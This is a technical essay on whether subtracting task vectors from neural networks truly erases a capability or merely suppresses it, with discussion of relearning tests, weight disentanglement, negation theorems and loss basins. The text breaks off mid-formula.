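# Does Subtracting a Task Vector Erase a Capability or Only Suppress It?

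## Task vectors, subtraction and what counts as removal

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using many adjustable numbers called weights. To train the network, an algorithm runs examples through it, measures how wrong the outputs are with a function called the loss, and adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss. Developers of large models usually train them in two rounds. Pre-training uses a large, varied dataset and produces a general model. Fine-tuning continues training those weights on a smaller dataset chosen for one task, such as recognising traffic signs. Fine-tuning normally leaves the architecture unchanged, so every weight in the fine-tuned model has a counterpart in the pre-trained one, and anyone who has both models can subtract one set of weights from the other.

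Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, did this and called the result a task vector. With θ for the full list of weights and τ for the task vector:

τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(pre-trained)

If fine-tuning moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.53, the matching entry of the task vector τ is 0.03. Adding τ to the pre-trained weights gives back the fine-tuned model. Adding the vectors of several tasks to the pre-trained weights gives a single model with some of the skill of each. This use has since become part of model merging, which Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, describe as a mainstream component of language-model development.

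Negation runs the other way. It subtracts a scaled task vector from a model's weights in order to make the model worse at the task:

θ(new) = θ − λτ

The positive number λ sets the size of the edit, and Ilharco and colleagues chose it by checking performance on held-out data. With λ = 1, the weight that was 0.50 before fine-tuning becomes 0.47. The edited model therefore lies on the straight line through the fine-tuned and pre-trained models, beyond the pre-trained one. The edit moves each weight in proportion to its change during fine-tuning, without removing any units or singling out particular weights for deletion. The aim is to reduce performance on the target task but not on unrelated "control" tasks, and Ilharco and colleagues reported roughly that pattern.

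Whether subtraction erases a capability depends largely on which model θ is. If θ is the fine-tuned model and λ is 1, subtraction restores the pre-trained weights exactly, so whatever fine-tuning added is gone. The harder case, which Ilharco and colleagues had in mind when they wrote about forgetting, is when θ is a pre-trained model that can already do the task to some degree. Fine-tuning then improves an existing ability, and τ records the improvement. Subtracting τ from the pre-trained weights applies the reverse of that improvement, but the formula doesn't establish whether this also removes the ability the model already had.

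### Why people want a model to forget

Ilharco and colleagues mention removing undesired biases picked up in pre-training, complying with regulations, and ethical cases such as stopping an image classifier from recognising faces or reading personal information in photographs. These are aims of machine unlearning, a wider field that grew up around European privacy law. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand the erasure of their personal data. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) explain in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that machine-learning researchers often read the article as covering trained models as well as databases, though that reading remains contested. Copyright disputes, such as the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in training, brought a second group to the field. Safety researchers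 want to remove knowledge from models that would help someone build biological or chemical weapons or attack computer systems.

In *The Term “Machine Unlearning” Is Overused in LLMs*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) complain that the term now covers privacy deletion, refusal training, copyright takedowns and the updating of stale facts, which call for different metrics. Bogen and colleagues make the distinction that matters most here, between removing information from a model's parameters and suppressing it in the model's outputs. In *SoK*, a survey of unlearning for language models, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) classify methods by which of the two their designers intended. They place task vector subtraction under removal, but they also ask whether methods intended for removal achieve anything more than suppression.

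How much the difference between erasure and suppression matters depends on who holds the weights. A company that serves a model through its own interface can filter inputs and outputs, and Ren and colleagues think suppression may often be enough in that case. Once the weights are public, anyone with suitable hardware can fine-tune them, and no one can recall the copies. Anyone willing to pay for the extra training can then recover a hazardous ability that the edit only suppressed, so evaluations should measure how much that training costs.

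### What a low score leaves open

Suppose someone subtracts a task vector and the model's score on the task drops to chance. In the original network, a circuit (a set of internal components) computed the behaviour. The low score is compatible with three quite different outcomes for that circuit.

The capability may be gone. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019), an early paper on forgetting in deep networks, illustrates this with a network that recognises handwritten digits. Some of its filters (small pattern detectors in the early layers) specialise in the digit 5, and others help recognise all the digits. An edit that destroys the 5-specific filters and leaves the rest intact produces something close to a network trained without any 5s.

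The capability may be intact but cut off from the output. One baseline in the same paper, called hiding, deletes the final layer's row for the unwanted class, so the network cannot give that answer for any input. Every earlier layer still computes whatever distinguished the class from its neighbours, so anyone can restore the classifier by supplying a new final row.

The circuit may instead be weakened, so that it is still connected and computes roughly the right thing, but its signal is too faint or noisy to outweigh the competing answers. This is an obvious possibility with subtraction, which changes many weights slightly, and the experimenter stops increasing λ when performance on control tasks begins to drop. Some components of a circuit may also be damaged beyond repair while others have barely changed.

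Accuracy cannot distinguish an erased capability from a suppressed one, because it measures only the model's final output. Other tests that query a model from outside have the same limitation. *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning* argues that the standard output-based metrics for unlearning often miss information left in intermediate layers.

### The relearning test

A person who cannot recall a list, or even recognise it, may still learn it faster the second time. Psychologists treat the time saved as evidence that some memory of the list remained. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, applies this classical measure to language models. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, make a similar argument from transfer learning. They note that a network pre-trained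 on relevant data tends to learn a new task faster than a randomly initialised one, even when the two start from similar accuracy, so its weights must hold something useful that the starting accuracy does not measure.

For an edited model the procedure is short. Fine-tune it on the lost task until it reaches a fixed score, and count the training steps or the examples this took. That further training is relearning. Then do the same with a comparable model that never had the capability, and divide:

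relearning ratio = cost in the edited model ÷ cost in the model that never learned the task

A capability counts as erased when the ratio is close to 1, so that the edited model has no head start. It counts as suppressed when it no longer shows in the output but the ratio is far below 1. In an invented example, both models begin at chance, and the edited one reaches 90% accuracy after 40 steps while the other needs 800. The ratio is 40/800, or 0.05, so the capability was suppressed. There is no natural cut-off between erased and suppressed, so a ratio of 0.5 is best reported as a number rather than as either verdict. The ratio also doesn't identify the state of the circuit, because a circuit cut off at the last layer and one slightly weakened throughout could both take few steps to restore.

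Unlearning researchers already use similar ratios. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes an "anamnesis index" with the same numerator and denominator, which measures relearning until a model comes within a chosen margin of the original accuracy. Without the margin, a fast recovery could look slow, because an edited model may regain most of its accuracy quickly and then take very long over the last few points. Golatkar and colleagues stop measuring when the loss falls to a threshold. *UNO* (2025), on generative models, instead fixes the number of updates and compares how far the edited and retrained models have recovered by then, so in that version a value above 1 is the bad sign. Tran and Woo add up the remaining error at every step of relearning, which gives credit for early progress that a single stopping point would ignore.

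All these measures depend on how the relearning is done. Tran and Woo make this explicit by including the training algorithm in their definition. Both models have to relearn with the same data, optimiser and step size, and a ratio obtained with one setup may not hold for another. This matters if an attacker can try different setups.

Ratios above 1 can also mislead. An edit that damages the whole network will slow all later learning, including relearning the lost task, so the capability will look erased when the model is only generally impaired. Teaching both models an unrelated new task would reveal this. The 2024 survey treats values well above 1 as a sign of over-unlearning and warns of a "Streisand effect", in which the edit leaves such an unusual trace that the private data become easier to find.

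### Choosing the model to compare with

Relearning a task in forty steps suggests that the capability was only suppressed if a model with no previous exposure would need many more. On an easy task, such a model might need only fifty. A badly chosen comparison model can therefore produce almost any verdict. If the comparison is a randomly initialised network, nearly every edited model will look suppressed, because the random network must first learn to process images or language at all.

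Unlearning research usually judges removal against a retrained model. Researchers split the training data into a forget set, whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, on which performance should stay the same. They then train a fresh model by the original procedure on the retain set alone. The most demanding standard based on this comparison, from Golatkar and colleagues, requires that the results of any function an attacker computes from the edited weights be statistically indistinguishable from the results of the same function on a network trained without the forget set. The amount of further training needed to recover the capability is one such function, so passing the relearning test is necessary but far from sufficient to meet this standard. The standard compares distributions because training runs with different random seeds end at different weights. One retrained model is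 only one sample, so a careful experiment uses several.

Retraining is an imperfect reference, and for a large language model it usually costs too much. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, add that how unlearning proceeds depends on when in training the model learned the forget set, which a list of the data does not record. Bogen and colleagues point out that retraining does not guarantee what a model will output. A model trained without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman may still be able to produce something that looks like him, because it generalises from its other training data. Erasure, as used here, therefore requires only that the edited model be no better placed than one that never learned the task, though it may still be able to learn it.

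When full retraining isn't feasible, the comparison model has to be matched in some other way. Zhou's design uses synthetic facts, each linking an invented entity to an answer. One copy of the model learns the correct link. A control copy trains on the same entities, answers and sentence formats for the same number of steps, but without the link between them. A third copy learns a wrong answer to the same question. All three then go through identical further training before relearning begins. If only the first copy relearns faster, the advantage comes from having learned the fact itself, because familiarity with the names or the form of the question would have helped the other copies too.

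### Forgetting examples and forgetting a concept

*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun et al., 2026) argues that the field has conflated two problems, which need different reference models. Untraining removes the influence of the particular examples in the forget set, so its reference is a model trained on everything else. Unlearning, in the paper's stricter sense, removes the concept or behaviour those examples represent, so its reference is a model trained without any example of the concept, including those outside the forget set.

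Untraining an example and unlearning the concept it represents can require very different changes to a model. If one ordinary photograph of a cat is deleted from a training set full of cats, a model retrained on the rest will still recognise the cat in that photograph. Untraining the photograph therefore means changing almost nothing, while using it to unlearn cats would require a large change. Retraining without an example does change the answer when the example is an oddity, such as a picture of a cat labelled "chair", because a network gives that label only by memorising it. The two problems coincide when the forget set contains every training example of the concept.

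People who subtract a task vector from a pre-trained model nearly always want to remove the concept. They build τ from a dataset that represents the task, but that dataset may never have been in the pre-training data, a possibility Triantafillou and colleagues note for language models generally. If it wasn't, the model already equals one trained without those examples, so untraining would change nothing and the model could still do the task.

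The same distinction matters for the relearning test, which divides the edited model's relearning steps by those of a retrained model. If the forget set holds a thousand pictures of traffic signs and the retain set holds a million more, a model retrained on the retain set will still recognize traffic signs and need almost no steps to reach the target score. An edited model that also recovers at once will have a ratio near 1, so a capability that was only suppressed will be counted as erased. The right comparison is a model trained without any pictures of traffic signs.

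For some capabilities, no model trained without the relevant data can exist, even in principle. Triantafillou and colleagues limit their definition to concepts that correspond to a well-defined part of the training data. They exclude edge detection in images, for example, because a model can learn it from practically any picture. Much of what people would like to subtract from a language model lies somewhere between edge detection and a well-defined concept such as traffic signs. It would be possible, though expensive, to train a model without chemistry texts. But the general reasoning that makes a model good at chemistry comes from everywhere in the data, and no one can say which documents to leave out.

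## What subtracting a task vector does to the network's function

People use "subtracting a task vector" to mean subtracting τ from either the fine-tuned model or the original pre-trained model, and it is easy to mistakenly apply a conclusion about one operation to the other.

Subtracting τ from the fine-tuned model at λ = 1 restores the pre-trained model, so relearning the task takes exactly as much training as learning it the first time. In *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization*, Sun and Raskutti (2026) define the negated model as θ(fine-tuned) − τ and prove that, in a wide enough network, its expected error on the task is very probably larger than the fine-tuned model's. Since this negated model is the pre-trained model, the proof shows only that fine-tuning very probably helped.

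Subtracting τ restores the pre-trained weights exactly only if the weights haven't changed since fine-tuning. If the owner trains the fine-tuned model on other data before subtracting τ, and this changes the weights by δ, the result is the pre-trained weights plus δ. But the model learned δ while its weights still included τ, so the arithmetic alone can't show how well the resulting model works or how much of the removed skill remains in δ.

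The harder case is subtraction from a pre-trained model that can already do the task. Much of the evidence comes from CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with captions and that can classify images without task-specific training. On eight image tasks, including traffic signs, handwritten digits and satellite photographs, a small CLIP model averages about 48% accuracy before any fine-tuning. *Task Vector Bases* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning on each task raises the average to about 90%. The eight task vectors contain the weight changes behind that improvement, but not the pre-training changes that produced the original 48%. When Zeng and colleagues subtract each vector from the pre-trained model, average accuracy on the targeted tasks falls to 24%.

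Definitions in the literature sometimes don't distinguish the two cases. *Mastering Task Arithmetic* (Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues, 2025) describes negation as subtracting the task vector from the pre-trained weights, which "suppresses or erases" abilities learned only from a specific task. But the pre-trained weights contain nothing that the model learned only in fine-tuning. If the subtraction lowers the score, it interferes with something that was there before fine-tuning.

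τ leaves out so much because of how gradient descent works. If fine-tuning consists of one pass of gradient descent over the whole dataset with step size η, the task vector is exactly −η times the gradient of the task loss at the pre-trained weights. *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (2025) points this out, and it means that subtracting the vector is a step of gradient ascent on that loss. After several passes the match is only approximate. *Model Merging* (2026) shows that when several task vectors are added, the gap between the merged model and a jointly trained one is of order η², depends on the curvature of the losses, and grows gradually with training. On vision benchmarks, *On Task Vectors and Gradients* found that the gradient from the first pass largely determines the size and direction of the whole task vector. With the usual classification loss, an example contributes to that gradient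 roughly in proportion to how wrong the model is about it, so an image that the pre-trained model already classifies correctly with near certainty contributes almost nothing. τ therefore mostly reflects the pre-trained model's mistakes on the task and contains little information about how it gets the rest right.

Subtraction moves the weights along one fixed line, whereas unlearning by gradient ascent recomputes the uphill direction after every step. When Zeng and colleagues compared the two on the small CLIP model, gradient ascent reduced accuracy on the target tasks to 2.7%, but it left only 0.3% accuracy on ImageNet, a large photograph dataset used as the control task, compared with 64.9% after subtraction.

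### The first-order approximation

Write f(x; θ) for the network's output on input x with weights θ. The gradient ∇f(x; θ) has one entry per weight, giving the rate at which the output changes as that weight changes. For a small edit:

f(x; θ − λτ) ≈ f(x; θ) − λ ∇f(x; θ)·τ

The dot product multiplies each entry of τ by the matching entry of the gradient and adds up the results. Under the approximation, the output on a given input changes by an amount proportional to λ and to this dot product, so if the dot product is zero, the output stays the same however many weights the edit changes. The largest term that the approximation ignores is proportional to λ² and to the curvature of the output along τ, so doubling λ quadruples that error.

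The formula is exact for any model whose output is linear in its weights, and it becomes more accurate as networks get wider. Sun and Raskutti prove a version for networks with attention layers, which let a language model relate the words in a text to one another. In their setting, the error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the layer width. Researchers had also hoped that the formula would hold approximately for ordinary fine-tuning, because fine-tuning changes the weights so little. The task vectors that Zeng and colleagues measured in CLIP models were between 0.33% and 0.65% as long as the full vector of pre-trained weights.

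In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) tested whether fine-tuning CLIP stays in the linear regime. They fine-tuned the models in the usual way, then applied the resulting task vectors to the linear approximation in place of the real network. The two would have performed alike if fine-tuning had stayed in the linear regime, but with all eight vectors added at once, the smallest real network averaged 71.4% and its linear approximation 57.1%. So for CLIP, the first-order formula is a guide to what subtraction does but doesn't reliably predict the score.

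### Weight disentanglement

Even without linearity, an edit can be well targeted. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues call the property that makes it so weight disentanglement. Take several tasks with no inputs in common, with task vectors τ₁, τ₂ and so on, and let θ₀ be the pre-trained weights. The network is weight disentangled if, for the scaling factors α₁, α₂, … under consideration:

f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂ + …) = f(x; θ₀ + αₜτₜ) when x is an input of task t

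f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂ + …) = f(x; θ₀) when x belongs to none of the tasks

Negating a single task means setting its α to −λ and the others to zero. The definition of disentanglement then requires the edited network to agree with the original on every input outside that task, but places no requirement on inputs inside it. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues note that disentanglement is separate from performance, and a network could satisfy the definition perfectly even if the subtraction did not reduce its performance on the target task.

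The assumption that tasks share no inputs fits digits and satellite photographs better than it fits a language model's tasks, because the same chemistry question can belong to both a hazardous task and a harmless one.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measure how far a real network departs from ideal disentanglement by comparing a model edited with one task's vector to a model edited with two tasks' vectors. The disentanglement error is the rate at which the two models disagree on the first task's inputs, plus the corresponding rate for the second task. In the small CLIP model, the error is low near the pre-trained weights and rises once the scaling factors pass 1. Pre-training seems to create this disentanglement. When they fine-tuned randomly initialised networks of the same design, each learned its own task to some extent (48.5% accuracy on average), but adding the vectors gave 5.5%, about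 the level of an untrained network.

Their main practical proposal is to fine-tune the linear approximation itself, also called training in the tangent space. For negation, they chose the scaling factor that lowered target accuracy the most while preserving 95% of the model's ImageNet accuracy. The table gives average accuracy (%) on the eight target tasks for three sizes of CLIP.

| | ViT-B/32 (smallest) | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 (largest) |
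|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained model, no edit | 48.4 | 55.2 | 64.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, vector subtracted from the real network | 24.0 | 19.2 | 18.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, vector subtracted in the linear approximation | 14.8 | 10.8 | 12.1 |
| Linearised fine-tuning, vector subtracted in the linear approximation | 10.9 | 11.3 | 7.9 |

Linearised fine-tuning increases forgetting by up to 13.1 points, with about the same loss of accuracy on the control task. An untrained network scores around 5% on these tasks, so a network that scores 7.9% is close to untrained when measured by accuracy alone.

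### The features cannot change in a linearised model

The same equations have a consequence for relearning. The linearised model is

f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + (θ − θ₀)·∇f(x; θ₀)

The linearized model's gradient with respect to θ is ∇f(x; θ₀) for every θ. The entries of this gradient are the model's features, the fixed quantities that it combines to produce an answer. Subtracting a task vector changes how the model weights these features but not the features themselves. The models in the bottom row of the table, which has two of the three lowest scores, therefore keep all their features by construction.

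If linearised fine-tuning fitted the task perfectly under squared error by changing the outputs by g, then the pre-trained model's error was g, and subtracting λτ raises it to (1 + λ)g. Retraining shrinks each component of the error by a fixed factor per step. That factor depends only on the step size and the gradients at θ₀, which the edit does not change. If λ = 1 and each factor is 0.9, the edited model starts with twice the pre-trained model's error and returns to the pre-trained level in 7 steps. It reaches 1% of g in 51 steps, compared with 44 for the pre-trained model. By this calculation, subtraction in the linear regime adds only a few steps to an attacker's retraining.

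That doesn't yet prove suppression, because the definition compares the edited model with one that never had the capability, and such a model would have different gradients. Linearised fine-tuning gives a hint of how different they might be. On the small CLIP model, it nearly matches ordinary fine-tuning on most tasks, but Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues got only 27.8% on average when they linearised a randomly initialised network of the same design. A random network is too weak a comparison, though, and it would take an experiment to find out how far behind a CLIP model trained without the task would be.

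The infinite-width theory does not help distinguish erasure from suppression, because the difference is largely about what happens to learned features, and the theory is tractable because it assumes that features are not learned. In Sun and Raskutti's proof, the pre-trained weights stay close to the initial random weights, and the gradients barely change over that distance. A network that had never seen the task would then have almost the same features as one that had, and pre-training would give no advantage beyond a smaller initial error. Real pre-training evidently does more than that, since the randomly initialised networks failed badly at task addition.

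### What later work adds

Work since 2025 has mostly asked why disentanglement occurs and how to get more of it. Yoshida and colleagues show that linearising a model isn't enough. In the linear regime, the vector for task A leaves task B alone only if

∇f(x; θ₀)·τ(A) = 0 for every input x of task B

They measure violations of this condition with τJp, the average squared size of the product over both directions of interference. Across the 28 pairs of the eight image tasks, pairs with a smaller τJp kept more of their accuracy when the two vectors were added, with correlations between −0.61 and −0.84 depending on model size. These correlations are for addition, not subtraction. Penalizing τJp during fine-tuning produces vectors that interfere less and requires only unlabelled inputs from the other tasks. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*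 (2026) proposes a curvature-based penalty for the same purpose that needs no data from the other tasks.

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, look for the cause of disentanglement in the pre-trained network. They treat each column of a layer's weight matrix as a feature and call the network specialised if different tasks depend on separate sets of features. They prove that specialisation is sufficient for disentanglement under the linear approximation, but acknowledge that networks are rarely specialised in practice. When two tasks share a feature, the task vector for one generally has a non-zero entry where the other's gradient is also non-zero, so the proof no longer guarantees disentanglement. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Finetuning* similarly describes interference as fine-tuning that modifies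 parameters critical to other tasks.

Liu and colleagues propose penalising fine-tuning updates whose columns are not at right angles to one another, and they prove that this reduces interference. They also find that the columns of a pre-trained CLIP model's weight matrices are nearly perpendicular, and read this as a sign of specialisation. This is weak evidence on its own, because random vectors with several hundred entries are also nearly perpendicular.

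All these methods aim to limit an edit's side effects, which can work against erasure. Suppose recognising traffic signs and recognising shop signs both depend on the same detectors for edges, lettering and simple shapes. An edit that mustn't disturb shop-sign recognition has to leave those detectors mostly intact, so they remain available to anyone retraining the model on traffic signs. The better an edit protects other tasks, the more of these shared features it is likely to leave. The amount of overlap between tasks varies, and it affects forgetting scores as well as relearning.

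### What the negation theorems bound

Zeng and colleagues prove a theorem about subtracting a task vector from a pre-trained model. It concerns the loss on a control task:

loss(θ₀ − λτ) − loss(θ₀) ≤ S·C·(3/2 + ε)

Here C is an upper limit on the squared length of every task vector, ε is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two task vectors, and S is an upper limit on the curvature of the control task's loss near that task's fine-tuned weights. The theorem assumes that fine-tuning has converged and that λ is at most 1. The proof bounds the distance between the edited weights and the control task's fine-tuned weights. Close to a minimum, the loss can rise by at most S/2 times the squared distance from it.

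The bound means that a short vector does limited damage to other tasks. But the proof uses only the length of τ and its angle to the control task's vector, so a random vector with the same length and angle would satisfy the same bound, whether or not it caused any forgetting. Zeng and colleagues tested something close to this as a baseline, replacing each task vector with its projection onto a few random directions and subtracting that. The small CLIP model's ImageNet accuracy hardly suffered compared with real subtraction (63.3%), but its target accuracy was 48.2% both before and after the edit. The bound may also be quite loose. The task vectors they measured had lengths of up to 3.2, so C is around 10, and the bound guarantees little unless S is small.

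A theorem in *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers the target task without assuming linearity. It applies to a one-layer Transformer, a minimal version of the architecture behind most language models, that takes a list of tokens as input. In each task, the correct label is +1 if the pattern μ occurs more often in the input than the opposite pattern −μ, and −1 if it occurs less often. Other tokens don't affect the label. The dot product of two tasks' μ patterns, α, determines how the tasks are related. They are aligned if α is positive, irrelevant to each other if it is zero, and contradictory if it is negative.

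Starting from small random weights, Li and colleagues add the vector for task 1 and subtract λ times the vector for task 2. They prove that the loss on task 1 stays small, apart from a term proportional to λ, while the loss on task 2 stays above a constant, if

- the tasks are irrelevant to each other and λ is zero or more, or
- the tasks are contradictory and λ lies in a range that depends on α, with an upper limit of order 1/α².

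For aligned tasks, the theorem guarantees a high loss on task 2 only if the two patterns are not too similar and one adds little or none of task 2's vector. It does not cover subtraction.

The condition for irrelevant tasks includes λ = 0, where nothing has been subtracted and the model does badly on task 2 because it never learned it. So the theorem describes a model that ends up unable to do task 2, but doesn't require that it ever could. This differs from showing that subtraction removes an ability learned in pre-training.

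To solve a task in this model, the attention layer must concentrate on the tokens that carry the label, and a constant fraction of the units after it must respond to μ or −μ. In Li and colleagues' proof, the loss on task 2 is high if either condition fails, so the theorem can hold while half of the circuit still works.

The accompanying experiment shows that a low score can be misleading. Li and colleagues trained image models to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, and coloured the digits red or green so that colour could also indicate the answer. They then combined two task vectors as in the theorem and picked the scaling factor that gave the largest gap in accuracy between the two tasks. When colour carried no information in task 2, accuracy after subtraction was 95.0% on task 1 and 50.3% on task 2, which is chance. When the two tasks used colour in opposite ways, task 1 stayed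 at 94.2% and task 2 fell to 5.0%. When both used it the same way, the best choice was to subtract nothing, which left task 2 at 90.5%.

Reversing the answers of a model that scores 5% on a two-way choice would give 95% accuracy. The edited networks' scores closely resemble those of a model that classifies by colour. With the proportions of red and green digits that Li and colleagues give for their experiments, a classifier that ignored shape entirely would score about 95% on task 1 and about 50%, 5% and 90% on the three versions of task 2. These scores cannot show whether the edited networks could still tell a 3 from an 8.

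Neither theorem bounds how much further training is needed to relearn the capability. That amount depends on the gradients at the edited weights and on the path training takes from there, and a bound on the loss at one point does not constrain either.

### A network with two weights

A constructed example small enough to calculate by hand makes the difference concrete. Let a network have an input x, a weight u that turns the input into a feature, and a weight a that turns the feature into an output:

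output = a·u·x

For x = 1 and a target of 1, a working model has u = 1 and a = 1. Suppose fine-tuning strengthens the output by raising a to 1.5 while u is held fixed. The task vector τ is then 0 for u and 0.5 for a. Subtracting 2τ from the working model lowers a to 0 and leaves u at 1. The output is 0, so the model fails completely even though the feature is intact.

The edited model relearns the task by gradient descent on half the squared error, with a step size of 0.5. Each step computes the error e = 1 − a·u, then adds 0.5·e·u to a and 0.5·e·a to u. The output goes from 0 to 0.5, 0.844, and 0.992, passing 0.99 on the third step. A model that never learned the task might start with both weights at 0.01. Its progress is very slow at first because each weight's update is proportional to the other weight, and both are tiny. Its output is only 0.03 after seven steps, reaches 0.97 after thirteen,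 and passes 0.99 on the fourteenth. The relearning ratio is therefore 3/14, or about 0.21, so the capability was suppressed.

The outcome depends on which weights fine-tuning changed. If u had also been free to move, gradient descent would have treated the two weights alike, and training with small steps towards a target of 2.25 would have taken both to 1.5. Subtracting 1.98τ would then give u = a = 0.01. These are the weights of the model that never learned, so relearning would take 14 steps and the ratio would be 1. Subtracting the full 2τ would set both weights to zero, where both updates are zero, so plain gradient descent would leave them there.

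| Starting point | u | a | Output | Steps to pass 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned the task | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 14 |
| Fine-tuning moved only a; 2τ subtracted | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Fine-tuning moved only a; 1.98τ subtracted | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 3 |
| Fine-tuning moved both; 1.98τ subtracted | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 14 |
| Fine-tuning moved both; 2τ subtracted | 0 | 0 | 0 | never |

The first-order formula is exact when only a changes, because the output is then linear in λ. When both weights change, the output is (1 − λ/2)², but the formula gives 1 − λ. At λ = 2, the true output is 0 and the formula gives −1.

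The ratio also depends on the comparison model, even here. If the model that never learned starts with both weights at 0.1 instead of 0.01, it needs 8 steps, and the suppressed model's ratio rises from 0.21 to 0.38.

The toy model has no control task, so nothing stops the experimenter from raising λ until the output is zero. In a real network, the control task usually limits λ well before that point. A vector less than 1% as long as the full set of weights can hardly wipe out most of them, though it could still destroy a small circuit if it were concentrated there. The toy also has only one training example, so it measures relearning in steps and ignores how much data would be needed, which may be the greater obstacle to relearning a hazardous skill. Finally, u stands in for many layers of features, most of them shared with other tasks. The experimenter chooses whether fine-tuning moves u,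 but in a real network training determines how much fine-tuning changes the features and how much it changes the way later layers use them. That split can't be inferred from either τ's length or the score after subtraction.

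## What loss basins and permutation symmetry say about removal

Subtracting a task vector moves a model along a straight line through weight space. Anyone with both endpoints can test the models in between, and several researchers have tried to use the loss along such a line to infer whether two networks work in the same way. If that inference were reliable, researchers might be able to use it to distinguish erasure from suppression without any relearning.

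The basic quantity is the loss barrier, a rise in loss on the path between two sets of weights. On the straight line between θ₁ and θ₂, its height is

barrier = max L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − ½[L(θ₁) + L(θ₂)]

where L is the loss or the error rate and the maximum is over α from 0 to 1. If two classifiers have error rates of 8% and 10%, and the worst model on the line between them has an error rate of 40%, the barrier is 31 percentage points.

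This formula suits two models that are about equally good, but subtraction is meant to raise the loss on the target task. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, negation raised the small CLIP model's average error on the target tasks from about 52% to 76%. Even if the error rose in a straight line, the formula would subtract the endpoints' average of 64 from the maximum of 76 and give a barrier of 12 points. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2023) instead compares each point on the path with the weighted average of the two endpoints, so a straight climb counts as no barrier.

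### Linear mode connectivity

By 2018, researchers had found that curved low-loss paths connect networks trained from different random starting weights. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) asked when a straight low-loss path connects two networks, which is a stricter requirement. They trained two copies of each randomly initialised image classifier, differing only in the order of the training images and the random alterations applied to them. For every network except a very small one, error on the straight line between the two copies' weights rose to the level of random guessing.

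They then trained a single network before copying it. When they copied ResNet-20, a small image classifier, after 2,000 steps (3% of its training), the barrier between the finished copies practically disappeared. The larger ResNet-50 needed about 20% of its training. To check whether this was only because later copies had less time to drift apart, Frankle and colleagues also gave every pair of copies a full-length training run for two of the networks, and the barriers were the same.

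### Where a subtraction ends up

Fine-tuning starts long after this early phase. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) fine-tuned ImageNet classifiers on photographs, clip art, quick sketches and chest X-rays. They generally found no barrier between two models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint on the same task. Models trained from scratch had clear barriers between them, even when they shared their random starting weights. On clip art, two fine-tuned models were 178 units apart in weight space, compared with 822 for two models trained from scratch.

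Neyshabur and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning stays in one basin, which is loosely a region whose models are joined by low-loss paths. Their stricter definition also requires the region to be convex, so that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, and the loss to rise outside it. However, *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found that fine-tuning one pre-trained language model can lead to any of a small set of basins, whose models generalise differently to unfamiliar text.

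These experiments look at models between two fine-tuned endpoints, whereas negation leaves the pre-trained model in the opposite direction from the fine-tuned one. For small edits there is some reason to expect the two directions to look alike. If the pre-trained weights θ₀ are near a minimum of the control-task loss, then

L(θ₀ − λτ) ≈ L(θ₀) + ½λ²·τᵀHτ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature. The sign of τ has no effect on this expression. If the fine-tuned model kept its general ability, a model the same distance away on the other side probably did too, as long as the higher-order terms are small. Experimenters also stop increasing λ when control performance drops, so they don't end up with a model whose control loss is high.

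Two models can share a loss basin and still differ internally. Neyshabur and colleagues compared the activations of two models fine-tuned on the X-rays, using an index on which 1 means identical up to rotation and scale. No loss barrier separated the models, but the index was 0.67 in the first layer and 0.16 in the last block of layers. For two models trained from scratch, it was 0.04 in the last block.

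### Basins around language models

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, studied the loss landscape around individual models. They added random noise to all the weights of models with seven or eight billion parameters and re-ran benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics, coding and refusal of harmful requests. Scores barely changed up to a certain amount of noise, then collapsed. Pre-training appeared to create a wide basin for basic ability, and later training created nearby basins for particular capabilities, some of them narrower. In Llama and Qwen, coding scores collapsed at noise levels that barely affected general knowledge scores.

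A task vector differs from random noise. When Zeng and colleagues subtracted random projections of their task vectors, target accuracy didn't change, which fits what Chen and colleagues found. But Chen and colleagues also searched for the most damaging direction, and every capability collapsed at the smallest step they tried in that direction.

Their theorem about fine-tuning shows how different the two cases are. It concerns the average score of a model with noise of standard deviation σ added to each weight. If that average starts at p, then after any change of length d it is at least

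Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

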